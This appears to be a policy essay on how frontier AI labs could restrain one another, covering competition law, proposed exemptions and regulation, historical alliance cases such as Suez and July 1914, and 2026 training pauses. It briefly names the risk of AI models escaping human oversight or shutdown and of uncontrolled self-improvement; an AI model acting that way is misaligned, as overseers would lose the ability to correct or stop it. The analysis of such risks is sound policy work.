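Since 2004, companies have had to decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The most useful precedent for labs is from 1999, when the Commission cleared an agreement by the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe, who had agreed to drop their least efficient models. The agreement reduced choice, but buyers would save on electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution. Labs could cite it in support of a minimum safety standard.

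In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. It did not fine Daimler, because Daimler had reported the others. A shared safety standard is therefore much easier to defend if each lab remains free to exceed it. A joint delay is harder to justify under Article 101 because customers go without a product now, and the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened.

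### Which checks are safest

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction in American law. It treats collaboration on incident reports, model flaws and defensive methods as legally safer than collaboration on release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation. The ranking below applies that distinction, and the cases above, to the checks a group might use.

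| Measure | Legal risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Low | Leave out prices, costs, customers and product plans |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Publish the criteria, and let no lab grade a rival |
| A minimum safety standard | Moderate | Let labs exceed it, and let outsiders help to write it |
| Joint delay of training or release | High | Obtain an exemption, or have a government require the delay |
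| Collective punishment | High if the lab loses something it needs to compete | Give notice and a hearing, and leave the penalty to a public authority |

Shared safety tests carry some legal risk. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. If an agreement to delay training is illegal, so is any penalty for breaking it, such as a forfeited deposit. Embedded evaluators avoid most of these problems because each lab admits its own evaluators.

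### What the authorities have said

American officials have mostly told the labs that they need no antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that by 17 September none had asked for one, though the Justice Department was considering an update to its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information.

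The labs disagree about whether they need a waiver from competition law. Amodei wants a narrow one. Like Altman, OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane said OpenAI didn't need one to work on safety, even with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

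Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that labs are cautious about even the safest measures. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have discussed how to spot distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training on its answers. But Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The essay comes from people who advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, so they have a position to defend. Company lawyers do have reason to be careful, though, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Even if Kanter is right that sharing warnings is legal, a lab's lawyer may still be afraid to approve it, and his assurance doesn't cover a joint slowdown.

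ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC investigation that became public on 30 September concerns unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The investigation was easy to mistake for a response to the labs' cooperation because the news came a day after the White House Accord, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. It began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* relays a Reuters report that the FTC also expects to examine METR. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

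The FTC's power to police deception could help partner labs. A lab that publicly claims to be keeping a safety promise while secretly breaking it might be deceiving its customers. The FTC could then act against that lab alone, without its rivals having to agree on a punishment.

### Three ways to get permission

| Route | What it requires | Time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The companies describe their plan to the Justice Department and supply documents | Often months | The department says whether it intends to sue, but states and private plaintiffs still can |
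| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The government finds a threat to national defence or preparedness, sponsors the agreement and supervises meetings; the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive agreement would work | About five months for pandemic supplies in 2020 | A defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims |
| A specific statute | Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 20 months for cybersecurity, counting from the 2014 guidance | Whatever Congress chooses |

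The Justice Department can move faster when it wants to. Early in the pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A business review letter from the department would suit a defined project such as a common test, but few lawyers would rely on one for an open-ended slowdown, because a customer or a smaller rival could challenge the slowdown in court. The Defense Production Act offers better protection, but only if the government wants the agreement. Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe "a hoax", so his administration may not want one.

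Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. Their bill would exempt information sharing, as well as agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if their sole purpose is to reduce a listed security risk. The list includes losing the ability to oversee or shut down a model, and self-improvement that could lead to such a loss. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand but would not have to wait for approval.

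The protection has limits. If sued, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. That could be hard for a market leader if the delay preserved its lead. The attorney general could also get an injunction by showing that the delay was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful lab overtake the others.

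The bill is less clear about punishing a partner. The *One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal. In the bill itself, the ban on boycotts covers only information sharing, and the separate clause on delays doesn't mention them. A group might argue that cutting off a reckless lab's computing power "limits" its training, but a cautious lawyer would assume that the sponsors meant what they wrote in their summary. The bill would still help partners enforce a lawful agreement, because it could be an ordinary contract and a lab that broke it could owe the others damages, whereas courts won't enforce an illegal agreement.

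A person familiar with the matter told reporters in September that lawmakers had folded the bill into the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December.

### Amodei's five principles

A law that requires every lab to slow down avoids the antitrust problem, because the labs are obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves. Labs may also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Another reason to prefer regulation is that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as Amodei put it in his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

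On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes them in detail.

| Principle | What would change for a partner that now answers only to its peers |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | It must assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine its models, and the government can block training, internal use or release |
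| Embedded evaluators | It cannot refuse them, and they come from the government or a licensed organisation |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | It must observe the waiting period before a new model helps to build the next |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires, and blocks models that pass one without them |

The power to block is the biggest change because it replaces the threat to race, which partners may be unwilling to carry out, with an order that requires no sacrifice from them. Fines alone could be too small to deter a lab. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that set penalties of up to $1 million a day. A lab that expected to earn $500 million from an early release could pay the maximum for sixteen months before it lost money.

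The duty to assess risks would achieve less by itself. Zvi supports it but thinks a lab could easily game its reports, and he notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California law alongside its own policy. He has the same doubt about audits. The fifth principle may solve both problems, because an agency that can stop a training run can refuse to let it start until the report is good enough.

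Congress is considering weaker versions. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require incident reports, outside verification and plans for severe risks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, is adding disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. In the Senate, negotiators have discussed government auditors and a procedure, involving the federal courts, for blocking models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, but Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the 56 Democratic senators would need at least 11 Republicans to join them.

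In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House might create something between a pact and a regulator, modelled on FINRA. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. Government supervision makes that kind of collective punishment lawful, and a private group of labs lacks it.

### Objections

Many critics share Karpf's suspicion of rules the leading companies propose. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that the plan would raise rivals' costs, because a constraint Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit much more easily than a startup can.

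A law can answer the point about startups by exempting small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June proposal combined a threshold for computing power with a test of revenue or research spending. A computing threshold can still be set too low. HotAir carries a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. If that is accurate, legislators should raise the threshold.

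The charge about evaluators is harder to dismiss. The American Conservative points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A rival would be entitled to ask for a different evaluator, though these ties don't show that METR's findings are biased. Amodei's plan allows for that request, because the government could license several evaluators or send its own staff. Townhall would rely on product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, and he has the better argument for catastrophes, since no company could pay for the damage.

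Others fear that an unchecked regulator with the power to block any model it considers too risky could favour a friendly company or punish a critic. A statute with published thresholds, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would leave officials less discretion than they used in June 2026, when the government imposed export controls without such a law. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public. The government lifted the controls after 18 days while reserving the right to reconsider, and members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was.

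The law would also leave out foreign labs, or at least those that don't do business in the United States. HotAir notes that a Chinese model released in November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's best on one index. A private pact would leave out foreign labs too, so this objection applies to slowing down by either method. Amodei replies that export controls on chips can slow Chinese labs in the meantime. The United States could also require foreign developers to pass the same tests before selling to American customers, although it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

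### Laws that already bind single labs

The EU AI Act has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. They must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order a model off the market. The law covers American and Chinese labs that offer their models in Europe, whether or not they belong to any group. It gives the Commission much less power over a model that a lab trains in the United States and uses only internally.

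New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, which Anthropic supported. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced these state laws and California's. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only weaker state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

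California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does the most to make a lab keep its commitments. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A lab can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

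Each partner could therefore write the same limit into its own framework, and California could fine any lab that broke it. The labs would need no exemption if they chose the limit separately, but an agreement to adopt it would be subject to the Sherman Act.

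## How states have restrained their allies

California can fine a lab that breaks its own safety framework. Allied states have no comparable authority above them, so a government that fears that its ally will start a war has to stop it by its own means. Historians and political scientists have studied many such attempts, and their work is probably the best evidence on how partners restrain each other. But it concerns armies and territory, and states differ from companies in ways that limit what labs can learn from it.

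### The precedents that writers on AI use

Writers on AI mostly look for precedents outside alliances, and a favourite is Asilomar. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced this moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Katja Grace studied the episode in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), and in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) she cites it as a case of researchers holding back a promising technology. Biologists seem to have kept to the moratorium, but it covered only a few kinds of experiment for seven months, when nobody had much money at stake, and the US government soon made the rules a condition of its research grants.

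Writers mainly bring up arms control when they ask whether rival countries could verify an AI treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI projects that need thousands of specialised chips might be no harder than checking nuclear weapons has been. His cases involve adversaries, who expected cheating from the start.

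Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb, as a model for an alliance of democracies that would build superintelligence together. Aschenbrenner also mentions that neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent. That clause would be more relevant to partner labs than the pooling.

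An earlier episode in nuclear physics is closer to the labs' problem. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results in March, and Szilard's colleagues in New York then published theirs. One laboratory's refusal ended the attempt, until the war made secrecy easier to organise.

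Writers on AI do not appear to have studied how one lab might hold back another by drawing on research about restraint within alliances, or on wartime pledges against a separate peace, the Suez crisis or Germany's assurance to Austria-Hungary in 1914. The comparisons with labs below therefore appear to be new, and they hold only as far as the labs' circumstances resemble those of the states.

### Why states ally with countries they distrust

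In a survey of European diplomacy, *Alliances, 1815–1945*, Schroeder (2004, first published in 1976) finds that governments often allied with a country to gain influence over it. He therefore calls alliances "tools of management" as well as weapons. He argues that the strict definition of an alliance, a treaty that obliges states to help each other with armed force in stated circumstances, misses much of what alliances are for.

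On this view, a cautious lab might sensibly join a group that includes a reckless one. But a pact that keeps its members from fighting each other can also free them to act against others. Moul (1983), in *European Great Power Pacta de Contrahendo and Interstate Imperial War, 1815-1939*, points out that a great power attacking a small country needs another great power to stay out of the way, not to send an army. He examined non-defensive alliances between European great powers and concluded that even weak commitments favoured wars on minor states. Austria and Prussia, for example, reached an agreement in January 1864 and attacked Denmark together a few weeks later. Two leading labs could likewise successfully restrain each other while agreeing to overlook what each does to smaller rivals or the public.

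Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two opposite fears that states have about their allies. One is abandonment, when an ally fails to help. The other is entrapment, when an ally drags its partner into a fight over something the partner cares little about. Firmer support reduces the danger of abandonment but may encourage the ally to take risks. Snyder observes that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally but less over its enemy, which makes it hard to restrain a friend and deter a rival at the same time.

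The danger of entrapment may be smaller than it sounds. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally that an American promise had emboldened. The United States did fight in Korea, Vietnam and Libya partly out of concern for its reputation or because it had come to treat allies' interests as its own. But the lack of clear cases of entrapment doesn't show that allies are harmless, because the United States has tried to limit this danger when allying with countries it considered risky.

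### Guarantees with conditions

A state can limit the risk by promising help only in certain circumstances. The political scientist Brett Benson classifies alliances by these conditions in a *Web Appendix* (2012). Under what he calls an unconditional compellent alliance, a state can threaten a rival, and its ally must help if the rival fights back. Under a conditional one, the ally has to help only if the rival refuses the demand. Defensive alliances are usually narrower still, covering only attacks by somebody else. Benson has also found that defensive alliances can increase violent conflict if they allow a member to strike first.

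Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) uses a formal model to show that moral hazard in an alliance can also prevent war. An enemy may leave a country alone because an ally's backing has made that country more willing to fight.

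Labs would get little of that benefit. If partners promised to send engineers and computing power to any lab that lost control of a model, the help could limit the damage. But the promise could also make a lab less careful, and the lab's boldness would not deter anyone from harming it. The partners could promise emergency help to every lab, for the public's sake, but make a lab pay for that help if an evaluator finds that it broke the shared rules.

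Governments that expect consequences for breaking promises make narrower ones. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, studied alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that democracies allied with each other were more likely to promise consultation than automatic military action. They attribute this to the consequences that democratic leaders face for breaking their word. Labs that value their reputations might likewise prefer to promise only to talk before they act. Each lab could then still go ahead, but it would lose the advantage of surprise.

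### When an ally listens

Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, use a three-player model to show that an ally can influence the threatened country as well as the country making the threat. The ally's influence depends on how much the threatened country values the alliance. For example, suppose a country would lose 3 points by giving in to a demand and 2 by fighting, so it prefers to fight. Its ally advises it to give in and says it will otherwise end the alliance. If the alliance is worth 4 points, the country would now lose 6 by fighting, so it gives in. If the alliance is worth only half a point, the country would lose 2.5 by fighting, so it ignores the advice.

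Likewise, if a partner lab gains little from membership, its partners' disapproval will not change its plans, however large or powerful those partners are.

Pressman (2002), in *Leashes or lemmings?*, uses three British and American decisions of the 1950s to test several explanations for why one ally succeeds in restraining another. He finds that the outcome depends on capabilities, interests and communication together. Power alone explains less, because a strong ally may not care enough to use its strength, or may fail to make clear that it will. In 1954, for instance, the United States considered military action to save the French army in Indochina. Britain was much weaker, but its refusal to take part helped keep the Americans out.

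In a later book, *Warring Friends* (2008), Pressman adds six American attempts to restrain Israel. They succeeded in 1973, 1977 and 1991, and failed over Israel's nuclear programme in the 1960s and before its wars of 1967 and 1982. He picked the cases for what they could teach, so they don't show a general success rate. He focuses mainly on whether the restraining government was united, whether the ally deceived it, how serious the ally thought the threat was, and whether the ally had another way to deal with the threat.

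A state can also restrain an ally partly by helping it, as the United States did with Israel in 1991. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel during the Gulf War, hoping to provoke a response that would break up the coalition against it. The United States sent Israel anti-missile batteries and put great effort into hunting the launchers, which gave Israel less need to retaliate. It also made retaliation harder by refusing to provide the identification codes that Israeli aircraft would have needed to fly safely among American ones. Similarly, a lab that says it must escalate to pay its bills or defend its customers against hackers may respond better if its partners offer help as well as objections.

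### The Quebec Agreement

Britain led the early research on an atomic bomb. In October 1941 Roosevelt proposed a joint effort, but the British were in no hurry to accept. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them, and Britain had little bargaining power left. In January 1943 the Americans sharply cut the information they shared with the British.

Churchill restored the partnership by appealing to Roosevelt in person. On 19 August 1943 they signed a secret agreement in Quebec under which

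- neither country would use the bomb against the other,
- neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent,
- neither would pass information about it to others without the other's consent,
- the US president would decide what commercial use Britain could make of the work after the war.

A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the joint work from Washington. British scientists then moved to the American laboratories. The committee gave both governments a regular place to raise complaints, and its members knew enough about the project to understand those complaints.

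On 4 July 1945 Britain's representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The two governments had followed the consent clause, but it restrained nobody because Britain had no objection. Nobody knows whether the United States would have accepted a refusal.

Britain and the United States fell out over sharing information about the atomic bomb project. Britain had made promises to French scientists earlier in the war, and late in 1944 it let one of them visit Joliot-Curie in newly liberated Paris. The American general in charge of the project considered the visit a breach. Labs could have a similar dispute if they make a shared commitment without first disclosing what they have already promised to investors, customers and governments.

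Secrecy did more damage after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 to continue their cooperation once Japan was defeated, but the American copy of the agreement was lost in the files after Roosevelt's death. Congress, which did not know about the Quebec Agreement, banned most sharing of nuclear information in 1946. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain held a veto over American use of the bomb, they were appalled and insisted on ending the veto.

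In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent in exchange for some technical information and freedom to use nuclear energy commercially. It also let the United States have the whole supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the two countries had been sharing, for two years. Ore was the one thing Britain still had that the United States badly needed, and Britain traded it for information instead of using it to defend the veto.

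Britain soon had reason to regret the loss. In December 1950, a few days after Truman spoke publicly about possibly using the atomic bomb in Korea, British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to get a say in the decision. In the published statement, Truman expressed only a "desire" to keep him informed. Close nuclear cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had built its own hydrogen bomb and become a more useful partner.

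### Promises not to make a separate peace

According to the *Introduction* to 1914-1918-online's article on alliances, eighteenth-century rulers could overturn even wartime alliances quite easily because religion and ideology mattered little to them. A country at war therefore had to worry that its ally would make a deal with the enemy and leave it to fight alone.

On 5 September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised not to make peace separately or propose peace terms without the others' agreement. The promise held for three years despite heavy losses. Each country needed the others to keep the German army divided, and Russia also relied on British loans and had a secret promise of Constantinople. The Bolsheviks, who took power in the revolution of November 1917, rejected the old government's commitments and made peace with Germany in March 1918. By then Germany had already begun to move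 troops west for its spring offensive.

France and Britain made a similar promise in March 1940, and it failed within three months. As the French army collapsed, the British cabinet briefly offered to release France from the promise if the French fleet sailed to British ports. But it dropped that offer in favour of a hurried plan to merge the two countries, and France signed an armistice on 22 June without handing over the fleet. Eleven days later the Royal Navy attacked French ships in Algeria and killed nearly 1,300 sailors. The promise could not keep a defeated country fighting, but a release clause agreed in advance might have secured the fleet, which was what Britain most needed when France gave up.

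The pledge of 1 January 1942 lasted longer. Twenty-six governments promised to use their full resources against the Axis powers and not to make a separate peace. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all kept the promise, though historians disagree about how serious the 1943 German-Soviet contacts in Stockholm were. The allies depended heavily on one another, and after Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, Stalin had little reason to trust another German promise.

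A lack of information nearly caused a crisis among the Allies in March 1945, when American agents in Switzerland met a German general who wanted to surrender the German forces in Italy. The Americans told Moscow about the contact but refused to let Soviet officers attend the talks. Stalin accused his allies of negotiating behind his back, and Roosevelt was furious. When the German forces signed their surrender at the end of April, a Soviet general attended. Telling a partner about sensitive work may therefore not be enough to reassure it, and letting it send an observer does little harm if there is nothing to hide.

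A government could tempt one lab to abandon a shared limit by offering it a large contract or a lenient licence, much as an enemy could tempt one ally with a separate peace. Partners could promise to tell each other about any such offer before accepting it, but they could not promise to refuse every government demand, because they have to obey the law.

### Suez

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which Britain and France largely owned. President Eisenhower urged both countries not to use force, but they secretly agreed with Israel that it would attack Egypt to give them an excuse to intervene and protect the canal. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later.

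Britain needed dollars to defend the pound, and oil from elsewhere once the Suez Canal was blocked. Its reserves fell by about $280 million in November 1956, to less than $2 billion. The United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or to send emergency oil. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, announced on 3 December that it would leave Egypt, and had withdrawn its troops by 22 December. A week after the announcement, the IMF made $1.3 billion available.

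American pressure on Britain during the Suez crisis worked because Britain depended on American help, and because Eisenhower was willing to humiliate his closest ally in the last days of his re-election campaign. The United States also told Britain what it had to do to get financial help, and arranged that help promptly once Britain complied. North Korea, in its dealings over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could not always count on gaining something by complying.

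France had been more careful and arranged its own IMF credit in October, before the attack. It wanted to fight on in November, but its troops were under joint command with the British and could not easily continue alone. A lab that plans to escalate could similarly protect itself beforehand by building up cash or computing power, but that would be a poor warning sign because every ambitious lab does both.

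American pressure reversed the invasion but did not prevent it. Eisenhower had made his opposition plain, but Britain and France hid their plan from him, and Britain's leaders thought he would tolerate the result. In Pressman's terms, the United States had the capability to restrain its allies and an interest in doing so, but had not communicated that it would use its financial power against an ally.

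Kwoun, in *Friends Against Friends*, asks why the United States opposed its friends so strongly when Egypt was weak and the danger of a wider war seemed limited. Kwoun argues that governments publicly restrain an ally when a crisis could set a precedent for another dispute between them. Labs could behave the same way. A lab might object to a partner's fairly harmless early release because it fears that, if it stays silent, the partner will later cite that silence to justify skipping a test on a much more dangerous model.

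Restraining an ally through its dependence gives it a strong reason to become independent. The alliance survived Suez, but the crisis strengthened the case in Paris for relying less on the United States and for building a French nuclear bomb, which France tested in 1960.

### July 1914

Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary began as a conditional guarantee, with the treaty of 1879 requiring each to help the other if Russia attacked it. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* uses this alliance to illustrate the problem Snyder describes. A guarantee that is too strong makes the protected country reckless, and one that is too weak tempts its enemy. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, managed the problem by insisting on the condition. When officers in Vienna talked about attacking Russia in the late 1880s, he told them Germany was not obliged to join an Austrian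 war of aggression.

His successors gave up that restraint. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary asked how Germany would respond to action against Serbia. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support even if Russia intervened, and his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed it the next day. Before the Kaiser left for a cruise, they urged Vienna to act quickly and asked for no limit on the action and no say in the demands on Serbia.

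On 28 July 1914, after reading Serbia's conciliatory reply to the Austrian ultimatum, Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote that there was no longer any reason for war and suggested that Austria-Hungary stop after occupying Belgrade. Austria-Hungary declared war that same day. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, passed on the suggestion late and in a weakened form. He pressed Vienna hard on the night of 29 July, but the next day the head of the German army urged his Austrian counterpart to mobilise against Russia. These conflicting messages led the Austrian foreign minister to ask who was in charge in Berlin.

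German leaders made the promise partly because they feared abandonment by Austria-Hungary, their only dependable ally among the great powers. But some historians, most notably Fritz Fischer, argue that they wanted a war or were willing to risk one. If so, July 1914 was not a failed attempt at restraint, since the only government that could have stopped Austria-Hungary did not try until it was too late. The episode still shows how much harm an unconditional assurance can do, because Austria-Hungary would have been very unlikely to risk war with Russia without Germany's.

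Britain may have made the opposite mistake. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wanted to deter Germany without encouraging France and Russia, so he avoided saying clearly whether Britain would fight. Snyder notes that Grey's clear warning to Germany came too late to affect its decisions, and that historians disagree about whether an earlier one would have prevented the war.

A release clause can have the same effect as the Kaiser's promise. If partners agree that any lab may pass the common limit whenever it judges this necessary to stay ahead of China, they approve an escalation without knowing what it will be. Bismarck's treaty, by contrast, named the event that would bring Germany into a war. Partners should also choose one person to speak for the group during a dispute, so that a lab cannot pick the most convenient of several answers.

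### From allies to labs

The cases suggest four things that help a partner to restrain another. Labs have some version of each, though usually a weaker one.

| What restraint relied on | Among allies | Closest equivalent among labs |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Britain needed dollars and oil in 1956 | Labs need chips and cloud computing, mostly from companies outside the group |
| Early knowledge | The Americans told Moscow about the talks in Switzerland | Embedded evaluators, if they may report quickly to other labs |
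| An agreed forum | The Combined Policy Committee | The White House Accord's regular meetings, which deal with standards |
| Willingness to bear a cost | Eisenhower risked his closest alliance | A lab could give up joint projects or income, if its owners let it |

Pressure based on dependence carries over least well from states to labs, because a lab that loses a partner may gain that partner's customers, while an army that loses an ally may lose the war. Suppliers and large investors are in the position most like Eisenhower's. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and owns part of it. But Google also competes with Anthropic, so cutting Anthropic off would raise the antitrust problem again. A regulator, or a supplier that trains no frontier models, could use this kind of pressure more credibly.

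Companies can't sign treaties, but a lab's promise could still be stronger than an ally's. Where competition law allows it, labs can put their promises in contracts, which courts can enforce. No court could enforce the solemn pledge of 1914 when Russia left.

Owners and governments can overrule the person who made a promise. Congress overrode Roosevelt's promise to Churchill, and the Bolsheviks overrode the Tsar's promise to his allies. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. An understanding between two chief executives would be even more fragile than the board's decision. Labs can reduce this risk by having their boards approve each shared commitment, publishing it, and requiring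 any buyer of the company to accept it. A government could still order a lab to go ahead despite the commitment.

Unlike the invasion of Suez, a short breach by a lab may also bring a lasting lead. Britain could withdraw its soldiers and leave Egypt in control of the canal, but a lab that deletes a forbidden model keeps what its researchers learned from training it. Time is also shorter. Britain completed its withdrawal 54 days after the Israeli attack, which was quick for a war, but in Gan's scenario the second half of the racing labs' progress takes about three months. Pressure that took as long as it did at Suez would use up more than half of that time, even if the partners noticed the breach on the first day.

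Labs should therefore pay more attention to how allies have prevented a decision than to how they have punished one. A duty to consult before a large training run, with enough notice for an evaluator to review the plan, doesn't require labs to depend on each other or risk a race. It resembles the promises that democracies tend to make to their allies, and it would have revealed the gap in the American position before Suez, because Britain would have had to ask what the United States would do. A lab that intends to deceive its partners will not consult them honestly, but it would have to lie about a specific plan to people who had agreed beforehand what the right answer was, and its own engineers would know it was lying.

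## Judging from the 2026 record whether pledges restrained anyone

No lab had a duty to consult its rivals in 2026. Several labs nevertheless paused training or held models back that year, and some of their leaders have cited these steps as proof that they take safety seriously. A partner deciding how far to trust the others needs to know how much restraint those steps involved, and whether any lab ever caused another to hold back. Four tests help:

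- The step cost the lab something, such as sales, time or part of its lead.
- People outside the lab could see it.
- It would not have happened anyway. A lab may hold a model back because it is short of chips, and almost any company would stop some work after its software broke into another firm.
- A rival changed its conduct because of it.

A deliberate, visible pause that sets a lab back shows that the lab can restrain itself, but only a change in a rival's behavior would show that it restrained anyone else.

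| Step in 2026 | Cost to the lab | What outsiders could see | Likely without any pledge? | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | Probably large | The restricted access, from April | Partly, if chips were short | Possibly some imitation |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments, for several weeks in the summer | Modest | Nothing until most of the work had resumed | Yes, after its own incidents | None known |
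| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | Modest | Its own announcement | Yes, after Hugging Face | None known |
| OpenAI pauses again, by 25 September | Unclear | Its own announcement | Yes, after another incident | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | An October launch | The missing product | Perhaps, as the model was unreliable | None known |
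| Meta delays a Muse model, disclosed by 15 September | Unknown | Its own statement | Unclear | None known |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Up to six weeks | A line in its prospectus, then an essay | Partly, to prevent theft | None by 4 December |

No lab is known to have made any of these steps conditional on what a rival did.

### Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and announced Mythos on 7 April. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, it gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, through a closed programme called Project Glasswing. It limited access because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Zvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that general release would have given any attacker with a credit card a way into every major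 operating system and browser. Anthropic opened models of this class to the public in June, once it had stronger safeguards.

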